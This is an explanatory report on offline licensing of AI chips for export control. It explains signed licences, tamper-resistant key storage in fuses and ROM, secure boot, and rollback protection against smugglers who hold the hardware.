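# Offline licensing of AI chips: keys the owner cannot overwrite, secure boot and trustworthy licence checks

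## What offline licensing is and whom it must resist

Offline licensing is a proposed way of controlling AI chips after their makers have sold them. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that Nvidia sells to data centres. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The licence is a small, digitally signed file that allows that one chip a stated amount of use. The chip checks the file itself, without a network connection.

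Suppose a company in a permitted country buys a batch of these chips, loads the licences that came with them, and then ships them to a buyer barred by export rules. The chips will keep working until their licences run out. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives a sample licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work), which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in a little under eight days. Each chip then checks for an unused licence, finds none and stops computing. The new holder can restart it only by applying to the licence issuer for a new licence, and must identify a chip that the issuer believes is somewhere else.

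*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence states how much work the chip may do. The meter counts that work in clock cycles, arithmetic operations, energy or some other measure. When the count reaches the limit, the throttling action halts the chip, reduces its performance or cuts only one capability, such as moving data to and from memory. All three parts must be secure, because a forged licence, a meter that undercounts or a halt that the owner can skip would each let the chip run without permission.

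### The smuggling problem

Two reports of January 2024 brought the idea into the debate over AI policy. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called it an "operating licence" and compared it to the product licences that unlock commercial software. The report also sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless the chip had up-to-date firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) and, where the rules required one, a current licence.

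Ten days later, Kulp and six colleagues at the research organisation RAND published an 81-page working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. According to its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper describes two mechanisms that could limit the uses of US-designed high-performance chips and analyses the attacks they might face. O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND team with proposing licensing as a tool of AI governance, while Petrie credits both teams.

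The RAND paper's subtitle, which is about exempting chips from two export-control categories, suggests that US export controls prompted the paper. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules a year later, it asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of dangerous AI models, and suggested that chips with such features could be exempt from the controls. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) explains why officials wanted a new approach. Exporters check buyers against an official blacklist, but a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, and investigators can need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips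 from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Because nobody can reliably tell who holds a chip after export, the government applies its controls broadly, which burdens harmless buyers too.

The trade has grown since. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 (range 211,000 to 1.09 million). The figure of "over 450,000" now cited in Washington comes from this estimate. Many of the chips were newer models, so their combined computing power equals that of about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

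The figure is a model's estimate, and the width of its range matters. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the same quantity in two ways. One used chips that went missing during export, according to indictments and press investigations, and the other used chips on offer in China, based on the number of sellers and the volume each one moves. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have yet to rule on most of them and some of the chips may never have arrived. The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling stays hidden. The central assumption is that about a quarter of it comes to light, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Grunewald and Fist of CNAS had earlier put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year, 169,000, is close, but the two are not independent,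 because Epoch AI relied heavily on the CNAS model to estimate sales inside China. Nvidia has not narrowed the range. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. He did not say how many chips went to Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company at the centre of the inquiry, as McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

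With offline licensing, the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have worked in the local data centre, and then in China until their licences ran out. A shell company that can fool an inspector can also submit a false licence application, and the issuer would have kept renewing the licences for as long as it believed the applications. But the smuggler would have had to repeat the fraud at every renewal, and a single failed inspection could have ended it. Petrie suggests that a regulator who finds chips missing could stop licensing them. Offline licensing lets the issuer act on what it knows about a chip, but the issuer has to get that knowledge some other way. This is why CNAS, in its January 2024 report, paired on-chip mechanisms with a way to track who owns data-centre chips and with some form of inspection.

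### How it differs from other controls

A remote off-switch relies on a command sent to the chip, so an owner can block it by keeping the chip off the network. With offline licensing, the chip stops if no licence arrives. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that the method therefore suits "air-gapped" data centres, which have no outside connection. In Petrie's simplest version, the owner of an air-gapped chip could collect its identification number and request a licence by email. The regulator needs no access to the machine, and Petrie thinks most owners would prefer this to remote monitoring and control.

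With offline licensing, an issuer who learns that a chip has been diverted cannot disable it remotely, and has to wait until the current licence and any others the holder has saved run out. Shorter licences reduce the wait but make more work for every honest owner. The terminology is not settled. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) uses "off-switch" for a design that checks signed licences on the chip, which is a form of offline licensing.

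Location verification differs from offline licensing in that it checks where a chip is. Usually, servers at known places send the chip a challenge over the internet and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The check does not stop a chip in the wrong place from computing. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the benefit is to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. Designers could combine the two methods, and O'Gara and colleagues mention chips that would restrict themselves if they detected that they were in a forbidden area.

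An export licence is a government's permission to send goods abroad. It binds companies and has no effect on how the chip runs. In November 2026, for example, the United States began to require one for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to McGuire. A government could tie operating licences to export licences. CNAS proposed that, for shipments to countries with a high risk of diversion, a chip should get its operating licences only while the buyer kept to the terms of the export licence. From here on, "licence" on its own always means the file that the chip reads.

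No AI chip on sale appears to enforce such a licence today. In December 2024 CNAS wrote that no widely deployed technology could keep an unauthorised holder from using an AI chip after export, and the steps taken since then concern where chips are located. Nvidia said at the start of December 2026 that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports, and the Chip Security Act, still a bill in Congress, would also require location checks. The closest commercial equivalent that O'Gara and colleagues found is Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor they already own. It shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence. It is much weaker evidence that such licences can be made secure enough for export control,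 because defeating an export-control licence would give a customer use of the whole chip rather than a few extra features.

Offline licensing has been slow to start, but not because chips lack the necessary parts. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 already had the most important security features for a basic version, and estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could add one to existing chips within a year. More than two years later, that has not happened.

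### Keys, hashes and signatures

A chip with no network connection has to check that a licence is genuine without outside help, which it does by checking the licence's digital signature. A toy example with small numbers shows how a digital signature works.

A licence might read "chip 4127, licence 9, 500 hours". The issuer first reduces it to a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Our toy hash is the sum of all the digits, which is 28. The issuer also has two linked keys, a private key, 7, which it keeps secret, and a public key, 3, which anyone may know. Both keys are used with the number 33. To sign the licence, the issuer raises 28 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 19. It sends this number with the licence as the signature.

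The chip holds only the public key. It raises the signature to the 3rd power (19³ = 6,859), divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 28. It then adds up the digits in the licence, also gets 28, and accepts the licence. If the owner has changed 500 hours to 900, the digits add up to 32 while the signature still yields 28, so the chip rejects the file. The owner would need the private key to make a signature that matches the new text.

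The toy example's fingerprint and keys are both far too weak for real use. An owner can change 500 hours to 5,000 and the digits still add up to 28, so the old signature still fits. A real hash function has to make it infeasible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can also work out the private key in a minute. Real keys of this type, called RSA keys, use a number of more than 600 digits, and their security depends on how hard that number is to factor. The signature scheme has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in service, which may be many years. McGuire notes that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI put current systems at risk.

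### The owner as the attacker

Most chip security protects the chip's owner by keeping thieves, spies and malicious software away from the owner's data. An iPhone's hardware, for instance, allows only genuine system software to run, which also helps to deter theft. With offline licensing, the person who holds the chip and controls the building may want the protection to fail. O'Gara and colleagues describe this as a different threat model, in which "the users themselves could be attackers". CNAS uses the word "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, whether a hostile state or an ordinary company dodging a regulation. Adversaries differ in how much they would spend and whether they would mind being discovered, so different settings call for different defences.

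The security blog struct (2024) likened the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games they have bought. In both cases, the customer physically holds the protected product and the mechanism protecting it. An owner of AI chips can also work in private for months, and a smuggler with 2,400 identical chips can ruin a few dozen while learning how to unlock the others. This is a reason to worry more about inexpensive attacks that work on every chip than about difficult attacks on a single one. Petrie also emphasises attacks that someone could apply at low cost to thousands of chips. Commercial security features offer limited reassurance here because, as CNAS observes, their designers did not typically plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware.

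The same circuit has to defeat smugglers and satisfy honest owners, who want the chips they paid for never to stop by mistake. According to Petrie, most AI chips belong to large companies that could cope with the paperwork.

The toy example suggests two obvious ways for an owner to escape the licence check. The owner could create a new key pair, write the new public key over the issuer's, and sign as many licences as they like, all of which the unmodified check would accept. They could also load firmware that never performs the check. A key that the owner cannot overwrite prevents only the first attack. Secure boot, a start-up process in which the chip runs a piece of code only if its signature is valid, prevents the second, but it also verifies signatures with a public key, and an owner who could replace that key could sign their own firmware. Each protection therefore needs the other, and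 the fixed key comes first. A licence check has a weaker hardware requirement than location verification. A chip that proves where it is must hold a private key that its owner can never read, or the owner could copy the key to another chip and have that one answer from a permitted country. A licence check needs only a public key, which the owner may read but must not be able to change.

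## Storing a key the owner cannot overwrite

The public key that a chip uses to check licences must be protected from replacement, but it does not need to be secret. Petrie counts this as a strength of his 2025 off-switch design. An attacker cannot extract a secret by scanning the circuit or measuring its power use, because the chip does not hold one.

A private key inside a chip, such as one used for location verification, must resist both. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that could prove to outsiders how their owners had used them, and note that anyone who stole the key could fake the proof. Offline licensing needs a private key in the chip only if the issuer wants the chip to send reports back. Petrie suggests two such reports in his 2024 design, one showing that the chip can no longer run old firmware and one showing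 that the owner has used earlier licences instead of saving them up.

A designer who confuses keeping a key secret with preventing changes to it will either needlessly hide a key that anyone may see or protect a secret with only a write lock. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for an open design for the security core of data-centre chips, including GPUs, calls for both confidentiality and integrity for the number from which a chip derives its private keys. The threats it lists to that number include an expert who physically analyses the fuses. For the keys that verify firmware, it calls only for integrity, because the threat is a glitch, a brief electrical disturbance that could make the chip misread a correct value.

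### Five places to keep a key

Mask ROM stores a key in the layout of the chip. Masks are the stencils for printing a chip's layers, and each bit reads as one or zero depending on whether the stencil leaves a connection at that point. The bits take up almost no room, and nobody can change them after manufacture without physically rewiring the chip. But every chip printed from the same masks has the same key. Changing the key requires at least one new mask, which is expensive on a leading-edge process, and chips already sold keep the old key.

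Storing a key in ROM also works only if the owner cannot switch the chip to a different key. On Qualcomm's QCS6490 processor, one fuse determines whether the chip takes its root hash from internal ROM or from another set of fuses. An owner who could blow that fuse and program the other set could replace the root hash the chip uses without changing the one in ROM.

An electrical fuse is a narrow conducting strip that a burst of current breaks. An intact fuse usually reads as zero and a blown one as one. Anyone who can operate the programming circuit can blow more fuses, but no command can restore a blown one. Each fuse needs a transistor large enough to carry the burst, so fuses take up far more room than ROM bits and designers limit how many they include. Petrie guessed in 2024 that an existing AI chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits, so there may not be room for even one 256-bit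 hash. A reset during programming can corrupt the value, according to the *Programmer's Guide* for OpenTitan, an open-source security chip.

Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator. A high voltage punctures its thin insulating layer and leaves a permanent conducting path. Antifuses are generally smaller than fuses and harder to read under a microscope, which matters when the stored value is secret. Petrie suggests supplying the high voltage from a pump circuit that several security blocks share, but warns that an attacker might disable the supply. A key already in place would survive, but the chip could no longer record anything new. Petrie also objects to keeping the licence key in antifuses because a factory has to write them and could write the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. Fuses carry the same risk. Both are one-time programmable memory, and from here on "fuse" covers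 either.

Flash memory stores each bit as trapped electric charge, which the chip can erase and rewrite. It is cheap, holds a lot of data, and suits keys that need to change, but a key in flash is protected from overwriting only while something else blocks writes. With AI chips, flash is usually a separate part on the circuit board, where the owner can reach it directly, and Petrie notes that standard flash is usually easy to rewrite from outside. Signing the contents prevents the owner from forging new contents, but the owner can still restore an old copy, because its signature is still valid.

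OpenTitan keeps some of its keys in flash. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes one arrangement in which each record carries a checking code that the chip computes from a secret number. The secret sits in one-time programmable memory, and only the maker's start-up code may read it. An owner without the secret cannot forge a record. However, protecting the public key now depends on keeping the secret, and anyone who extracts it can write any key to that chip.

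A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from small manufacturing differences, such as those that determine whether each memory cell starts as 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Nobody can choose the bits, so a PUF cannot hold an issuer's public key. It can supply a device's own private key, or the secret for a checking code like OpenTitan's. It needs little extra memory but requires error correction, because some cells don't start with the same value every time, and heat and age make more cells unreliable.

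PUFs also differ in what they protect. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a PUF built from memory cells does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering. One built into an enclosure around the chip can do so, because cutting into the enclosure changes the PUF's measurements, and the chip can then no longer derive its key or decrypt anything the key protected. Accidental damage to the enclosure could have the same effect, so an honest owner might lose a working chip.

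### Why a burned hash is hard to replace

Public keys can be too long to burn into fuses in full. One type that Caliptra accepts, which should withstand quantum computers, is 2,592 bytes (20,736 bits) long, so Caliptra's fuses hold a 384-bit hash of the key list instead. The firmware package includes the full list. The chip hashes it, and the boot fails if the result does not match the hash in the fuses, as CHIPS Alliance explains in its notes on the start-up code. A licence could include the issuer's public key in the same way. OpenTitan stores its keys in full because they are at most 64 bytes long.

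Fuses protect the key mainly because they change in only one direction. The write command in CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* fails if the new data would turn a one into a zero. Suppose the fuses hold a tiny 8-bit hash, 10110010. An owner who wants them to match a different key can turn zeros into ones but cannot clear the four ones, so the new key's hash must have ones in the same four places. Each place has an even chance of being a one, so about one key in 16 (2⁴) will work, and the owner could find one almost at once.

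A real 256-bit hash has about 128 ones. The substitute's hash must have ones in all those places, which has a chance of about 1 in 2¹²⁸, or 1 in 3.4 × 10³⁸. An owner who could test a billion billion key pairs a second would need more than ten trillion years on average. The number of ones varies, but fewer than one hash in a thousand has 100 or fewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ attempts are still too many to make. Having thousands of chips doesn't help a smuggler, because the chips all hold the same hash. Caliptra's longer hash has about 192 ones, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 2¹⁹².

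### What the write lock adds

These odds protect the key, but someone can still permanently disable the chip by blowing a few extra fuses. The altered hash then matches no known key, so the chip rejects all firmware, including the maker's. A smuggler has no reason to do this to their own chips, but a malicious tenant on a rented machine might. To prevent denial-of-service attacks, CHIPS Alliance requires designers who use Caliptra to control who can blow fuses after sale.

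Empty fuses are a bigger problem for offline licensing. A blank slot is all zeros, so any hash fits in it. The reference fuse map for Caliptra 2.1.1 has room for 16 hashes of the maker's keys, and a separate set of bits determines which one the start-up code uses. If the factory left the slots and these bits unlocked, an owner could write the hash of their own key into a spare slot and make the chip trust it, even though the fuses are one-way. The lock has to cover the spare slots and the selection bits, as well as the slot in use.

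Designs that store whole keys have another reason for a lock. An attacker might find a set of extra bits that weakens the stored key and still passes the chip's error check. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes this risk for the project's Earl Grey chip, but calls a successful malicious write unlikely.

Some fuses must stay writable so that a maker can revoke a leaked key on chips already in use. Caliptra puts these revocation bits in a separate partition from the hashes. An error-correcting code protects the hash from faults, which works because the hash never changes, but CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* warns that such a code will most likely fail once someone has added two bits. For most key types, it instead recommends three fuses for each revocation bit. The chip treats a key as revoked if any of the three has blown, so one faulty fuse cannot make a revoked key valid again.

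### From blank chip to production state

The factory has to do this work in the right order because most of the steps can't be undone. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* gives a sequence for Caliptra, which uses OpenTitan's circuits to control the fuses and track the chip's lifecycle stage.

A new chip has every fuse at zero. The tester moves it into a test state, which opens the debug port, a connection that lets engineers inspect and control the processors. The tester checks that the silicon works and writes the password-like tokens needed for later changes of state. The maker can close the port while the chip travels between factories. The chip then needs one of the tokens to enter its manufacturing state, in which the tester burns the hash of the maker's public keys into the fuses.

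The next step is to read the hash back. A bit wrongly set to one can never return to zero, and OpenTitan warns that writing the same word twice can make a device useless, so a chip with a bad hash needs a spare slot or has to be scrapped. Reading back confirms only that the fuses hold the number the tester was set to write. Starting the chip with firmware signed by the matching private key also confirms that the number was right.

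The next step is to lock the fuses against further writes. Each partition of Caliptra's fuses has a field for a digest, a short summary of the contents, and writing to that field locks the partition. For software-managed partitions in OpenTitan's version, the hardware checks only that the field is not zero, so even an incorrect digest locks the fuses. The lock takes effect at the next reset, so a careful tester would reset the chip and confirm that further writes fail. Other makers use a dedicated fuse instead. Qualcomm, for example, provides a write-disable fuse for the public key hash and tells customers to blow it once they have filled in the region.

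Moving a Caliptra chip to production also closes debug access, because the chip's state, stored in fuses, determines what the debug port can reach. The port reaches the processors in the test state but only the circuit that tracks the state in production. Without this step, the earlier ones would give little protection, because an owner could control the processor through the debug port and bypass the licence check without changing the key.

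Makers usually want to be able to reopen the debug port, since they need to examine chips that fail. Caliptra lets a maker do this on a production chip with a signed request. The fuses hold the hashes of eight public keys for checking these requests, and different keys can open different levels of access. OpenTitan's designers judged debug access to a production chip too dangerous. According to OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*, a maker can instead use a token unique to a returned chip to move it permanently into a repair state, and the hardware first erases the owner's data.

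That erasure protects an honest owner's data from a prying maker. It would not deter a smuggler, who would accept losing some data to get an open debug port. For offline licensing, the repair tokens and debug keys are therefore as sensitive as the keys that sign firmware. A stolen debug key opens every chip that accepts it, while a stolen OpenTitan token opens only one. OpenTitan offers a production state from which a chip can never enter repair. Chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion could use it, but the maker would lose its best tool for diagnosing faults in them.

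The factory is harder to trust with secrets than with public keys. An auditor can compare the public hash in a finished chip with the published value, but nobody can tell from the chip whether a factory worker kept a copy of its secret. OpenTitan writes its public root keys during the test state, while debug access is open, but the hardware prevents anyone from writing the chip's root secrets until the chip has left that state. OpenTitan still assumes that the wafer maker does not collude with the company that assembles and tests the chips. Caliptra lets buyers add their own random bits after delivery, so that a secret stolen at the factory is no longer enough to impersonate the chip.

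### Which keys an owner may change

In these designs, "owner" means the company that runs the chip. The owner gets its own keys, and the designs differ in how much those keys allow it to do. The table shows the main values in Caliptra's fuses.

| Value in fuses | Purpose | Who sets it | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's key hashes (384 bits each, up to 16) | Verify the maker's signature on firmware | Maker, in the factory | None once locked |
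| Revocation bits for the maker's keys | Retire individual keys | Authorised party, after sale | Can only revoke more |
| Owner's key hash (384 bits) | Require the owner's signature as well | Owner after sale, or factory | None, except by adding ones if unlocked |
| Debug key hashes (384 bits each, 8) | Reopen debug access | Maker, in the factory | None once locked |
| Device secret seed (512 bits) | Source of the chip's private keys | Factory | Can only be destroyed |
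| Field entropy (256 bits) | Owner's addition to the device secret | Owner, after sale | Each slot takes one value |

The documents differ on when the owner's hash is programmed. The fuse map in the version 2.1 specification lets the owner program it after sale, but that map is marked as needing an update. The later 2.1.1 map assigns the programming to the manufacturing stage.

In Caliptra, firmware for the security core needs two signatures, one from the maker and one from the owner. If the fuses hold no hash of the owner's key, the chip accepts the owner's key that comes with the firmware and reports it to anyone who asks for an attestation. The two-signature rule lets an owner refuse the maker's next update but not run firmware that the maker has not signed. This protects a licence check well but not completely, since the owner cannot remove the check but can decline an update that repairs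 it.

OpenTitan gives owners more freedom. The maker signs the first stages of code, the owner signs everything that runs afterwards, and the owner's public keys are in flash so that they can be replaced when the device is sold. To sell a chip, the current owner sends it a signed command to unlock ownership and then signs the buyer's public keys. The chip checks that signature and writes the new keys into a second slot. It keeps the seller's keys until the buyer's code has started successfully, in case something is wrong with the new keys. The maker can also approve a new owner, but only once the current owner has unlocked the chip. A maker that does not want ownership to change can build a version with one permanent owner.

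A licence check on such a chip would have to run in the stages that the maker signs, because any owner could legitimately replace it if it ran in the owner's part of the code. The issuer's public key would also have to stay out of the owner's slots, because otherwise it could be changed at each sale.

### Where to keep the issuer's key

The fuses described so far hold the maker's keys. Offline licensing adds the public key of the licence issuer, which might be a regulator. The proposals put this key in three different places.

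Petrie's 2024 design stores the licence issuer's key in the firmware, where the maker's signature protects it from change. This needs no new fuses, so it could work on chips already sold. In OpenTitan, code signed by the maker similarly contains the public key that the maker uses to approve new owners. Storing the issuer's key this way makes the issuer depend heavily on the chipmaker. Petrie thinks that makers should not decide who gets licences, because they have a commercial interest in the decision, but a maker that signs the firmware can replace the issuer's key in any release. Anyone who steals the maker's signing key can do the same, or remove the licence check.

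O'Gara and colleagues propose storing the issuer's public key in its own unmodifiable memory on the chip. The maker's firmware updates then cannot change the key, and the issuer can have an auditor read it back. This still requires trusting the factory to write the right value and lock the memory. Separate storage also helps less if firmware carries out the check, because a maker or thief who can sign new firmware can make it ignore the issuer's key. It makes the issuer independent of the maker's signing key only if a fixed circuit, or code in ROM, reads the issuer's key and enforces the result of the check.

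Petrie's 2025 design wires the public key into the mask ROM of thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each of which checks licences without firmware. No factory worker can load the wrong key, and the check doesn't depend on the maker's firmware signing key. The issuer has to trust the chip's designers and the foundry. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to compare with it.

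The ranking changes if someone steals the issuer's private key. If chips store their key in firmware, the maker can release a version with a new key and raise the minimum version number, so that updated chips can no longer run the old firmware. A key in mask ROM cannot be replaced on existing chips. Petrie proposes giving different batches different keys, so that one theft exposes only one batch. But changing a key in mask ROM means changing the mask, so each new batch key would add to production costs. Fuses would make separate batch keys nearly free, but would again require trusting the factory.

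An issuer can also plan for key replacement when it burns the fuses. Caliptra's single 384-bit hash covers a list of several keys, each with its own revocation bits, and NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* describes one hash that covers up to 16 keys on Jetson Thor, a computer for robots. An issuer could prepare four keys, store three of them offline and burn one hash for the whole list. With 384 fuses for the hash and three for each key's revocation bit, this would take 396 fuses, not counting error correction. The number of replacements is limited, however. AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes chips with room for three root-key hashes, of which the owner can revoke two. Revoking the third leaves the chip unable to start.

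Revocation has a more fundamental limit in offline licensing, wherever the key is kept, because a chip without a network connection can receive a revocation only if its owner loads it. An honest owner would do so, perhaps without noticing, if the issuer included the revocation with the next licence. A smuggler who has the stolen key can sign their own licences and has no reason to load anything from the issuer again. Revocation therefore protects chips that honest owners still hold, in case someone diverts them later, but cannot restore control over chips already diverted.

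Only defences built in before the theft work on diverted chips. One is to use a separate key for each batch. Another, which Petrie proposed in 2024, is to make the chip require signatures from several regulators, so that one stolen key is not enough. For a new chip, the most practical choice is probably to store a hash of several issuer keys in locked fuses, read it with a fixed circuit, and require more than one signature on every licence. Chips already in data centres do not have that circuit and may not have the spare fuses. The issuer's key would have to go in their firmware, where it would be only as safe as the maker's signing key and the chip's ability to reject firmware that the maker did not sign.

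## Making the chip run only signed code

Offline licensing usually depends on secure boot, because the licence check is code. Even if the issuer's public key is safe in locked fuses, an owner who can load other firmware can write a version that switches on the computing units without reading the key.

Secure boot makes the chip reject such firmware, but it relies on a fixed key belonging to the maker. Nothing else is needed to stop the owner from replacing that key, because its hash is in fuses and the code that reads the hash is in boot ROM, and the owner can change neither.

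With both parts in place, a 384-bit hash in the fuses is enough to protect firmware of any length. The maker can include other public keys in that firmware, along with the rules for reading a licence and for what the chip does when one runs out.

### When a licence check can do without secure boot

A licence check built entirely into the chip's circuits does not need secure boot. Petrie's 2025 design has thousands of licence-checking blocks. Each block also tracks how much licensed use remains and does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The blocks run no firmware, so the owner has none to replace. Firmware carries licences to the blocks, but Petrie treats everything outside a block as untrusted. Malicious firmware could withhold a licence, but that would only stop the chip from working.

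Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. However, the design works only if no calculation can bypass the blocks. An owner who can run any firmware and any program will look for a way around them, so auditors have to examine the chip's layout and confirm that none exists.

The main drawback of a check wired into the chip is that nobody can update it. If someone finds a flaw in the circuit, or a quantum computer breaks the signature scheme, every chip already sold keeps the weakness. Petrie proposes building several kinds of block into each chip, based on different algorithms, so that one discovery does not unlock the whole chip. That protects against a broken algorithm but does not help a regulator who wants to change the rules, for example by counting arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles.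 Wired checks also take longer to introduce. In 2024 Petrie estimated that a robust firmware version would take six months to develop and a hardware version two to four years to bring to market.

The essay *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* describes a technique that falls between the two. The maker signs one piece of start-up code, burns the matching public key into the chip and then destroys the private key. Nobody, including the maker, can change that code afterwards. A chipmaker could freeze a licence check this way and still update the rest of the firmware with other keys. But the frozen code would have to be free of serious bugs, and outsiders would have to trust that the maker had destroyed the key.

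A licence check that runs as replaceable firmware requires secure boot, and any check added to chips already in use is of this kind. A new chip could instead have a check wired into its circuits, or it could have both kinds so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

### From reset to the licence check

On a chip with a firmware licence check, the start-up process would go roughly as follows.

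1. When the power comes on, the hardware starts one small processor at a fixed address in boot ROM. The computing units stay off.
2. The boot ROM reads three values from the fuses: the hash of the maker's public key, the bits that mark revoked keys, and the lowest firmware version that the chip may run.
3. It copies the first piece of firmware into memory inside the chip. It has to do this before checking the code, because otherwise the owner could swap the code between the check and its use.
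4. It hashes the public key that came with the firmware and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. It also confirms that the maker has not revoked the key.
5. It compares the firmware's version number with the minimum.
6. It hashes the code and the version number together and uses the public key to check that the maker's signature matches this hash. If the owner has altered one instruction or raised the version number, the hash changes and the signature no longer fits.
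7. It starts the firmware, which verifies the next piece in the same way. Each piece checks the one after it until all the firmware is running.
8. The last piece verifies the licence with the issuer's public key. It switches on the computing units only if the licence is valid.

If any step of secure boot fails, the simplest response is to stop the boot. The computing units start switched off, so an owner gains nothing by making a step fail. O'Gara and colleagues point out that secure boot is already an extreme form of the throttling used in a licensing scheme, because a chip with inauthentic firmware does not start at all.

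Firmware can also fail these tests by accident, for example when a power cut interrupts an update and leaves it half-written in memory. If the chip simply stopped, a data centre that had done nothing wrong might have to discard it. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), describes systems that automatically restore a known good version. On a licensed chip, the backup copy would have to pass the same tests, including the minimum version. Otherwise an owner could deliberately damage the current firmware to make the chip fall back on an older release with a weaker licence check.

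The boot ROM cannot be patched because nobody can alter it. Bartock and colleagues note this limit for any unalterable starting point and advise keeping it as small as possible. A flaw in the ROM lasts for the life of every chip that has it. If the owner can exploit the flaw cheaply, the result is a class break, meaning an attack that works on every chip of that design. Even if the ROM has no flaws, someone who disturbs the chip's power supply at the right moment can make the signature check give the wrong result. Signatures cannot prevent this kind of physical attack.

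### Why recording the code is not enough

Measured boot, like secure boot, hashes each piece of code before running it, but it stores the hash and runs the code whatever the hash is. The chip combines each new hash with the stored value and hashes the result to get the new stored value, so later code cannot erase the record of earlier code. An outsider can then ask the chip for a signed report of what it has run.

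A bank that rents AI chips from a cloud company can use such a report to check the firmware before sending its data, and withhold the data if the firmware is not what it expects. A smuggler running firmware without a licence check has no reason to ask for a report and would ignore a bad one. Refusing to issue new licences without a good report would not stop the smuggler, whose firmware does not need licences.

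A stronger version, which *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* calls trusted boot, uses the hash to decide which secrets the code may have. The chip combines the hash with a secret number in its fuses to make an encryption key. Altered code has a different hash, so it gets a different key and cannot read files that the original code encrypted. This protects stored data well, but a smuggler wants the chip's computing power and doesn't need its secrets. A designer could encrypt something the chip needs to work, but the licence check would then depend on keeping a secret from the owner, which a public-key check doesn't require.

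Offline licensing can still use measured boot to let honest owners prove that they have installed an update. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for highly secure AI facilities, calls for accelerators both to verify their boot code from a root of trust in hardware and to store measurements of it, so that someone elsewhere can confirm which firmware started.

### Old firmware with a valid signature

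A signature on a firmware release stays valid even after the maker finds a serious flaw in the code. Rollback protection deals with this by storing a minimum version number in a counter that can only go up, usually in fuses. The chip refuses any firmware with a lower number, even if its signature is valid.

Suppose a chip has had three releases of its code, all with valid signatures. Version 1 predates licensing and has no licence check. Version 2 has a check, but it doesn't compare the chip number in the licence with the chip's own number, so a single licence works on every chip. Version 3 fixes that mistake.

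| Minimum version in the counter | Version 1 (no check) | Version 2 (flawed check) | Version 3 (repaired check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 2 | Refused | Runs | Runs |
| 3 | Refused | Refused | Runs |

With the counter at 1, licensing is voluntary, because the owner can go back to version 1 at any time. Every chip sold before licensing begins would start this way. Petrie therefore wants factories to raise the counter before selling new chips, and existing owners to raise it when they first install the licensing firmware. Governments could require the update by law or give owners who install it favourable treatment in future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty.

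With the counter at 2, the chip rejects version 1 but still runs version 2, which has the flaw. Even after the maker publishes version 3, an owner can keep version 2, or install version 3 to satisfy an inspector and then put version 2 back. A chip rejects version 2 only once its own counter reaches 3. The maker can program version 3 to raise the counter the first time it runs, but someone still has to install it. A smuggler who knows about the flaw will not do that, and nobody else can install it on an offline chip.

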